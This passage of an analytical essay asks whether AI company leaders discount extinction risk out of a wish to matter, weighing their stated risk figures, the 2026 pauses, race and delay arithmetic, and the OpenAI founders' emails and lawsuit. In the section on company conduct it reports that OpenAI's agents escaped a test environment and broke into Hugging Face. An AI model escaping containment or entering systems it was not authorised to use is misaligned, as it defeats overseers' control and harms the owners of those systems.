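Research on callings comes closer to the significance motive than research on business owners does. In 2009 Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson published a study of zookeepers, many of whom have degrees and earn very little. They interviewed some keepers and then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos. Keepers who felt they were born to work with animals found their work more meaningful and important. They were also more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and more likely to see it as a moral duty.

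A critic of AI companies could conclude from the survey that people will sacrifice a lot to continue work they find deeply meaningful, though the zookeepers were giving up their own money and evenings, and the survey did not ask whether they would put anyone else in danger. Those with a calling also held their zoos to a higher standard. A keeper who sees the animals' welfare as her duty is likely to notice a broken lock on the tiger enclosure sooner than a colleague who is there for the wages. An AI researcher who feels called to bring superintelligence safely into the world might likewise be the first to object to a careless release.

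There is some evidence that a calling can distort factual beliefs. Shoshana Dobrow Riza and Daniel Heller (2015) followed 450 young amateur musicians for eleven years. Those with a stronger calling in adolescence rated their own musical ability more highly, regardless of their actual ability, and were more likely to become professionals. This supports the idea that people misjudge obstacles to the work they long to do, such as a musician's lack of talent or, in Ruth's case, a 10% risk of catastrophe. But the musicians misjudged themselves, and nobody seems to have tested whether a calling makes people misjudge a danger to others.

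### The objection that the theory fits any disliked view

Several commenters on Kulveit's essay thought its method could discredit almost anything. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that one could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk, and that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. Another commenter complained that most people interested in memetics want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, so they seldom run experiments or make predictions that could fail.

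The theory fits four different outcomes, so it gives little reason to expect any particular one. Ruth has relieved her dissonance if she says that the risk is low, that the risk is high but her company is the safest, that machines deserve to inherit the Earth, or that she has resigned.

Kulveit agreed that he should have used several examples, and said he had similar concerns about how belief in doom spreads. But he denied that his method explains every belief. People stop at red lights because the rule is useful, he said, and many other ideas spread because they predict things well. He said he singled out successionism because it has no such practical use, because its ingredients, such as contempt for humanity, seem too unattractive to explain its success, and because almost no philosophers endorse the versions he discusses. He added that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly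 any position on ultimate value, so they tend to settle on one that suits beliefs they already hold.

This reply is reasonable, but it works by elimination, so it succeeds only if the arguments for successionism are bad. A reader who finds them convincing has no reason to look for another cause of the belief. Kulveit doesn't claim to refute them in the main text and puts his counterarguments in a short appendix. The reply is also much weaker against the belief that the risk is low, because that belief has obvious practical uses and many well-informed people hold it for reasons they can state and defend.

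He expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to AGI development, which is easier to test. But if comforting ideas turn out to be more common inside the laboratories, an equally good explanation would be that people who already held them were more likely to join.

### Two observations that would count against discounting

The discounting account would lose much of its support if people's risk estimates didn't fall when they joined a laboratory. Researchers could test this by recording the estimates of everyone who receives a job offer and asking again two years later. If those who accepted started at an average of 8% and those who declined at 14%, and neither average changed, the gap would be due to selection. If the average among those who accepted instead fell from 8% to 4% while the others stayed at 14%, discounting would be the more likely explanation, unless the new employees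 had learned something reassuring that the others hadn't. One-time surveys of AI researchers can't distinguish these cases.

If builders predicted smaller dangers well, that would also count against discounting. Before each release, staff could estimate the chance of specific bad events within a year, such as a system breaking out of a test environment or helping a criminal attack a hospital. If their estimates were accurate, about 10 of 50 events they considered 20% likely would happen. If 25 happened, they would have badly underestimated the danger, as the account predicts. If 10 or fewer happened, and they forecast no worse than informed outsiders with nothing at stake, it would be hard to argue that the wish to matter made them underestimate risk in general. They might still be wrong about the chance of extinction, which nobody can check against a record.

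## The case that builders see the risk and accept it

Several AI leaders have warned about the danger for years, and some put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If a wish to matter mainly made them underestimate the danger, one would expect them to play it down. They may be accepting the risk knowingly because they think the goal is worth it.

### What leaders have said about the odds

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Hinton signed it. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. It also didn't commit signatories to slowing down. Musk did not sign it, but that March he had signed an open letter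 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

Musk has kept to roughly the same figure since at least March 2025. In July 2026 he told The Economist that the risk of catastrophe was still between 10% and 20%, according to International Business Times' *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026) reports only that the interviewer suggested the figure and Musk did not deny it. In September he told China Media Group that a good outcome was about 90% likely and a bad one about 10%, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).

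*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. When CNN asked him for a probability in September 2026, he objected that a single number makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" if people take the right paths, and could be above 10% if they take the wrong one (International Business Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*).

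Amodei's two answers are compatible. If the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one, and the two paths are equally likely, the overall risk is 21%, within his earlier range. He is right that people can change the odds, but anyone deciding whether to keep building still has to judge how likely the industry is to take the right path.

Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that he did not know how anyone could estimate the chance of extinction. According to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026), he said that "whether it's 10 or eight or six," companies could not let egos or profit get in the way of their responsibility. He called a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he also said that OpenAI had not taken such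 a risk and never would. Yet he conceded in the same interview that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act on human intentions and values.

Altman used to sound more relaxed about the risk. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). He may have been joking. Taken literally, the remark would be one of the clearest statements by any AI leader that they knowingly accept the risk. His position in 2026, however, is that nobody should accept the gamble and that OpenAI can avoid it. If he is wrong that OpenAI can avoid it, he is underestimating the risk rather than accepting it.

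Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is a better example of someone who knowingly accepts the risk. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He presumably stays because he thinks his research makes a catastrophe less likely.

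These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within ten years, while Amodei's is for a catastrophic outcome, which many people might survive. Scribner notes that other people include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control. Hinton gave 10% to 20% in August 2026, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Builders can knowingly accept a risk only if they have a fair estimate of it, and nobody can yet check whether any of these estimates is fair.

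### What the companies did in 2026

A chief executive gives up little by issuing a warning, but delaying a product can cost the company a lot of money. Companies' conduct in 2026 is therefore better evidence than their leaders' statements, though that evidence is mixed.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

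In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

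Anthropic committed to only the first step. Its evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish unfavourable findings without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets other people watch the company but doesn't slow it down, and that every step that would slow it down depends on somebody else. Amodei answers that rivals need legal permission even to discuss a common limit, because competition law restricts such agreements.

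Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman said two days later that he meant slowing down, not stopping, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026).

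OpenAI had already paused some work. In July its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. OKdiario reports that Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models until it could make a case that continuing was safe. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which OpenAI had nevertheless released by 26 November.

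At the end of November, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90.

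The pauses suggest that the companies' leaders take the danger at least somewhat seriously, since they would have had little reason to delay their main products if they privately thought it was negligible. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period its chief executive recommended. A leader who believed the risk was 10% or more might still pause only briefly if she thought a long pause by one company would only let a rival overtake it.

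### The race argument

Builders often say that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better if a careful company gets there first. Altman made a version of this argument in his 2015 email about Google. According to Semafor, Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads that essay as a commitment to keep racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

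The argument can be put as a calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if a careful laboratory leads and a 25% risk if a rival does. If the careful laboratory joins the race, it will lead and someone will certainly build superintelligence. If it stays out, there is a probability *q* that a rival builds it anyway. Joining reduces the risk only if

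*q* × 25% > 20%,

so *q* must be above 80%. If *q* is 90%, staying out leaves a 22.5% risk and joining reduces it by 2.5 percentage points. If *q* is 60%, staying out leaves only a 15% risk, and joining adds 5 points.

The threshold depends on how much safer the careful laboratory is. If its own risk is 24%, joining helps only when *q* is above 96%. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises that risk to 26%, joining does harm even if a rival is certain to build superintelligence.

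Amodei replies that a careful company can improve its competitors, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He gives an example from recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If this influence cut the risk from 20% to 15%, joining would help whenever *q* was above 60%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect is usually good. But he objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that it could set a good example from second place.

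The calculation also differs between an individual employee and a company. If Ruth turns down her job, her employer will hire someone else, and her refusal will barely affect *q* or who leads. She can't take credit for the full 5-point difference between the two laboratories. She needs to know how much safer the work would be with her than with her replacement.

### The cost of delay

People who favour speed argue that waiting also harms people. Amodei grants that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, in Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, and Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder rests on the same idea. Asked at a conference in September about the fear that AI would kill everyone, Musk joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.

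About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the most generous assumption. A year's delay would then allow 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.3 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8.3 billion). If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, a reduction of about 0.36 points would be enough.

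By this arithmetic, a delay can easily be worthwhile. Anthropic's six-week delay would lead to at most about 7 million deaths, and it would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.08 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% should welcome such a delay if it removes even a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 points. Deaths from delay are therefore a strong reason to oppose long pauses that achieve nothing, but a poor one to oppose short pauses that improve safety.

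The case for hurrying depends heavily on giving future generations little or no weight. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people could live in the future.

### The models of Jones and Bostrom

The Stanford economist Charles Jones adds income to the calculation. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he imagines an AI that raises everyone's income by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. He assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

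His rule is to keep going until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At that point, the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything equals the gain from 10% growth. How soon society reaches it depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer.

| Value of extra income | How long to use the AI | Final income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
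| Each doubling adds the same amount | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

The first society accepts about eight times as much risk as the second, although both face the same technology and the same danger. If AI could make people infinitely rich overnight, the first society would accept any risk short of certainty, while the second would accept a risk of at most about 14%, because even infinite wealth would improve its members' lives by only a sixth.

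Jones finds that if AI also reduces ordinary death rates, even people for whom extra wealth quickly loses its value would accept a much larger risk than they would for wealth alone. This is because an extra decade of life may be worth as much to them as the one before, even if a tenth car would add little.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his argument on longevity. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have about 1,400, the average for someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

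The limit depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years, the limit would fall to 50%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but few people who want to slow down oppose ever building it.

Bostrom therefore also asks when to build it. The answer depends on the initial risk and on how fast safety research reduces it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the risk is 20% today and about 0.7% of people die each year while they wait. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year's wait reduces the risk by 2 points, which is well above the 0.7% who die. Waiting stays worthwhile for about eleven years, until the risk is near 6%. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, people alive now do best if it is built immediately.

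Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Researchers learn most about a system's dangers when they can study something close to it. Amodei similarly calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. But this strategy works only if someone can stop at the last moment, when the reward is closest and rivals may be only weeks behind.

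Bostrom's main models count only people alive today. He adopts that standpoint to see what follows from it and doesn't claim it is the whole of ethics.

### Where a wish to matter can enter the sums

These calculations don't require a significance motive. A doctor with no desire for fame could accept Bostrom's argument because she is tired of watching patients die. But the wish to matter could influence several of the inputs.

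It could raise the value of success, as it did when Ruth went from 10 points to 20. We can put her values into the race calculation, counting a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points. If she values success at 10 points, she should want the careful laboratory to join when the chance that a rival builds superintelligence anyway is above about 69%. If she values it at 20, the threshold falls to 40%, even though the danger and her estimate of it are the same.

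The wish for significance could also lead founders to overrate their own firms even more than they already do. A leader who wrongly believes that her lab is the careful one can cite a high risk for the industry as a whole as a reason to build faster.

Someone may also want to be there when transformative AI arrives. In July 2025 Musk said he had more or less made his peace with the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. A year later, after the interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (charliepgarcia, 2026) summed up Musk's attitude to a one-in-five chance that everyone dies as a willingness to "ride anyway".

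The wish to take part affects timing more than anything else. Suppose waiting 30 years would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, and Ruth values success at 10 points and counts catastrophe as a loss of 100. Building now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and building later is worth 0.97 × 10 − 3 = 6.7, so she should want to wait. If she adds 10 points for taking part, which she can do only if it happens during her career, building now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. That is more than 6.7, so she now prefers to hurry, even though waiting would give humanity the same technology at less than a third of the risk.

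There is little evidence that any leader reasons this way. Altman told Fortune that this would be "the most important work I ever touch", but in the same interview he called a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. He also said he would tell investors to accept a large loss if safety required a pause. Musk's remarks sound more like a wish to be present, though he jokes a lot and may just be curious.

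### People who never agreed

Even if a builder's calculations are correct, she is accepting the risk for eight billion other people. A mountaineer may accept a 10% chance of dying on a climb, but that doesn't entitle her to take a stranger's child with her. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman seems to accept the principle, since he said in an interview that no gamble with humanity is acceptable (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

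It is sometimes acceptable to endanger people without their agreement. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and airlines endanger the people under their flight paths. We allow this because the risk to each person is tiny, almost everyone benefits from transport, and elected governments set the rules. A 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high to meet the first condition.

Builders can reply that everyone stands to benefit from AI. Bostrom compares developing it to surgery, and most people would want an operation that offered them centuries of healthy life. Delaying AI also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, such as cancer patients waiting for a cure. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral.

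But a surgeon has to ask the patient, and here the patients would give different answers. An 80-year-old may have a lot to gain from haste. A ten-year-old can wait 30 years for a much safer superintelligence and expect to benefit from it. Parents might also refuse a gamble for their children that they would accept for themselves. A builder can't assume everyone agrees just because the average person would gain.

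A second reply is that nobody can refuse, because AI is coming anyway. Musk told The Economist that he saw no way to stop its "incredible momentum". In January 2026 Amodei called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If they are right, a builder who makes the outcome a little safer wrongs nobody, since people would have faced the danger without her.

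Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which technologies are profitable. Inevitability is also a weaker defense for a company's leader than for an employee. If three companies lead the field, each may truthfully say that the other two would continue without it, but the three together can't say that. Their leaders concede this when they propose to slow down together.

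The remaining reply is to let the public decide. Amodei told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us" and that he was uneasy about leaving it to a few private companies. In his second essay on pacing, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, while letting states set stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and introduced a bill to ban developing superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

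Oversight of this kind would come much closer to consent than a chief executive's promise. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei proposed to slow the race while his own company was winning it. According to OKdiario, Altman worries that people could use real fears about AI to argue that only a small group should have it. Both concerns are reasons to want public rules that bind every company.

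Politics is slow, though. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But if a company thinks the public should decide, and knows the public can't decide quickly, it has a reason to wait.

Even a vote in Congress would represent only about 4% of the people at risk. An international agreement could include many more, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

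## The case that money, power and rivalry explain more than meaning

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to win, not because of any theory of cosmic destiny. Many critics suspect that the people who run AI companies likewise want money, power and victory over their rivals, and that talk of gods and humanity's heirs helps them get these things. If they are right, the wish to matter explains very little, since the companies would behave much the same if their founders didn't care about their place in history.

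### Grand language as a way to raise money

The technology writer Molly White made this case in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman. She argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism are both thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's greed and inflated egos. Both assume that AGI is near, which White thinks distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased algorithmic decisions, while legislators are considering new rules. She also asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided that their own fortunes were indefensible.

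Karen Hao reaches a similar conclusion in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). According to The Economist's review, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, she regards "doomers" and "boomers" as essentially alike because both are pushing towards superintelligence. She thinks the heads of rival companies are in the same power struggle as Altman. The reviewer finds her comparison of AI companies with colonial empires excessive, but agrees that Altman has a gift for storytelling that helps him raise large sums.

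The sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that such stories work because investors in new technology can't calculate its returns, so they act on "fictional expectations", his term for credible stories about a future that nobody can check yet. An accounting start-up with a 20% chance of becoming worth $10 billion is worth about $2 billion today. If a second start-up promises AGI and says it could be worth $10 trillion, an investor who gives this only a one-in-a-thousand chance should still value the company at $10 billion. A founder who cared only about money would therefore have good reason to describe AGI as the most important project in history.

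The argument is less convincing as an explanation of what founders believe. A founder who sincerely expected AGI and was good at building it would also attract investors and become very rich, so her wealth doesn't show that she is insincere. Her sincerity might even help her raise more money. Warning that a product could kill everyone is also an unlikely way to avoid regulation, although it may shift regulators' attention from current systems to future ones.

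White concedes that some effective altruists give away much of what they earn. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledge partly answers her question about billionaires, but pledging money takes much less sacrifice than giving it away.

### What founders and staff stand to gain

By 2026 the sums were large enough to influence almost anyone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to Newsday (2026). OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of the company. If a delay for safety testing reduced that valuation by 1%, his stake would fall by about $300 million.

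Altman is the obvious exception, as he has said publicly that he owns no stake in OpenAI (Quartz, 2026). He may still profit indirectly. The Economist lists nuclear fusion and a cryptocurrency based on eye scans among his large bets. Fusion could become more valuable if AI uses more electricity, and so could the cryptocurrency if AI makes it harder to tell people from machines. His lack of shares is evidence against greed but not against a love of power, since he runs one of the most influential companies in the world.

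Share offerings add to the financial incentive because they let founders and employees sell their shares for cash. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, while Altman said in September that OpenAI would not do so that year. Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that SpaceX's planned offering could make him the world's first trillionaire.

### What the founders wrote in private

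OpenAI's founders discussed money and control by email long before the company was worth billions. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects messages that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI or that the company published. Although the messages were private, many were pitches to Musk, who was providing most of the funding. The two sides in the lawsuit also chose which parts of Brockman's private journal to publish. Musk's lawyers picked lines that made Brockman look greedy or dishonest, and OpenAI answered with longer extracts that show him struggling with his conscience.

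**Money.** In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions and was why they hadn't objected earlier to the control Musk wanted. The admission is credible because it embarrassed them. In his journal that year, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer questioned him in court about his fortune, Brockman said that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

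Musk wrote in 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. According to DW, Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity, always wanted a majority, and spoke of passing the company on to his children. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever objected that Musk's plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (also quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*).

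They were uneasy about Altman too. They told him they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* confirms that they asked this. If two of his co-founders couldn't tell what motivated him, outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from interviews.

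In these emails, concern for humanity is often hard to distinguish from a wish to beat Google. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote in 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". If he really feared a dictatorship, he wanted to beat DeepMind for humanity's sake. But in January 2018 he warned that without drastic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance", which sounds more like a fear of not mattering.

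Some of the grand language also appears in private. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This counts against the idea that such talk is only for the public, although he was writing to the man he hoped would provide the funding.

### The outcome of *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity that they then turned into a business. After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted this advisory verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that a substantial amount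 of evidence supported the jury's finding.

The verdict was about dates, so it doesn't settle whether the founders cared more about money or the mission. Musk said he would appeal and insisted that the only question was when they had enriched themselves, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers said he was trying to sabotage a competitor. Each side accused the other of being driven by money or rivalry while presenting itself as the mission's defender.

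### Why the motives are hard to separate

In 2017 the founders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars in computing power. They would have tried to raise that money whether they wanted to get rich, run a powerful company, defeat Google, protect humanity or be remembered for centuries, so their decision to raise it is almost no evidence of which motive they had.

A commenter on "OpenAI Email Archives" thinks people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it much better than anyone else, so he would expect them to make little sincere effort to join and improve someone else's project. They did found a rival to DeepMind, but people who wanted shares or power would also rather start an organisation than join one. Only choices where these motives would lead to different actions can help distinguish them.

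### Accepting low pay in 2015 and 2016

OpenAI first offered the members of its founding team $175,000 a year each. The day after the launch, it raised the offer to $275,000 because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone huge counteroffers. It also gave them 0.25% of the stock of Y Combinator, which Altman then ran. OpenAI estimated that the stock was worth about $260,000 at the time.

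Some of OpenAI's founders could have earned far more elsewhere. Brockman wrote that Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. Even if Zaremba received all his Y Combinator stock at once, he gave up about $700,000 in his first year. Others gave up much less. John Schulman had a $250,000 offer from DeepMind, which he thought he could negotiate up to $300,000, and OpenAI's terms were at least as good.

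Zaremba chose the work at OpenAI over more money. He couldn't count on getting rich from OpenAI later either, because it was a non-profit with no shares and AGI was a disreputable goal. Greed is therefore a poor explanation of his choice, but he may have been motivated by curiosity, duty or the quality of his colleagues rather than a wish to matter. Altman told Musk that recruits were saying DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side, which suggests duty and some pleasure in beating a rival.

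OpenAI's mission alone didn't persuade everyone. One candidate, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. When Brockman asked what to do about such cases, Musk replied, "Let's go higher." By 2019, OpenAI was planning to tell the public that its new for-profit arm would let it "attract employees with startup-like equity". People who join a leading AI company today can pursue its mission and be well paid, so we can't infer their motives from what the first recruits gave up.

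### Refusing Musk's terms in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders, including Musk, had decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise money, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk was rich, famous and willing to lead it. Brockman and Sutskever told him that they had the most to gain by joining forces, and that they would give up their equity and personal control to work with him. But they would not accept a structure in which he could become a dictator. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to stay.

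Brockman and Sutskever appear to have chosen the mission over money. They risked losing their main funder because they feared what one man might do with AGI.

However, money also gave them a reason to refuse. An adviser's notes suggest they might each have received only slightly more than a tenth of Musk's share. As an invented example, if Brockman would have owned 6% of a company led by Musk and 20% of one without him, he would have been better off refusing as long as the company was worth more than 30% as much without Musk. Brockman wrote in his journal that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics", in a passage that 3DTested reproduces from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. Refusing may therefore have served his freedom and his finances as well as the mission.

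A choice the founders faced that November is more informative. Musk now wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, for which he claimed he could raise $1 billion in a week. In a journal entry published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever would have preferred a for-profit company, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". A non-profit offered them no shares and uncertain funding, so this ranking suggests independence mattered more to them than getting rich. They may have wanted independence to protect humanity or simply to be in charge. Brockman also wrote in the entry that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the non-profit without Musk. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the year after Musk left the board.

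Musk's conduct supports White and Hao's emphasis on power. He had warned for years that no single person or company should control AI, yet he insisted on having control himself at the start. He could reply that his control would have been temporary. Money itself seems to have mattered less to him. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI promoted Microsoft's services. Musk said the offer made him feel nauseous, and that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool was worth far more than $50 million. He later turned down shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm, according to a message from the adviser Shivon Zilis. He may not have thought he was giving up much, because in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at 0% without a dramatic change.

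According to OpenAI, which was fighting Musk in court when it published the claim, he also said he wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars. If so, he wanted at least some of the money for another historic project. Brockman and Sutskever recalled him saying that he hated being a chief executive but needed the job "so that everyone will know that you are the one who is in charge". Kruglanski and colleagues would count wanting that kind of recognition as part of the quest for significance. Musk may well have wanted power, but if he disliked the job and wanted everyone to know he had it, he may have wanted it because it would make him matter.

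## What evidence about AI developers can decide between these explanations

OpenAI's early emails concern a handful of founders, and most of their choices fit several motives. Surveys cover far more people. If a wish to matter lowers builders' risk estimates, those estimates should be lower than those of similar people elsewhere and should rise again when builders leave. The pattern should be different if builders see the danger and accept it, or if they keep quiet about it for money.

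| Observation | Discounting predicts | Knowing acceptance predicts | Financial interest predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates of insiders and outsiders | Insiders give lower ones on the same evidence | Similar estimates | Similar in private, lower in public for insiders |
| Change on leaving a lab | The estimate rises | No change | Only public statements change, and mostly after people sell their shares |
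| Change when a danger becomes visible | Insiders revise less than outsiders | Both revise alike | Insiders revise in private but say little |
| Willingness to bear a cost for caution | Low, because caution seems unnecessary | Fairly high, if caution lowers the risk and the goal survives | Low, unless caution also pays |

The financial column describes someone who sees the danger clearly and protects her salary and shares. But a financial stake can also lead her to overrate reassuring evidence, which would lower her private estimate of the danger, just as a significance motive would. If money is the cause, the drop should be largest among the people with the most shares, whereas a significance motive should lower estimates most among those who most want to matter.

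### The AI Impacts surveys

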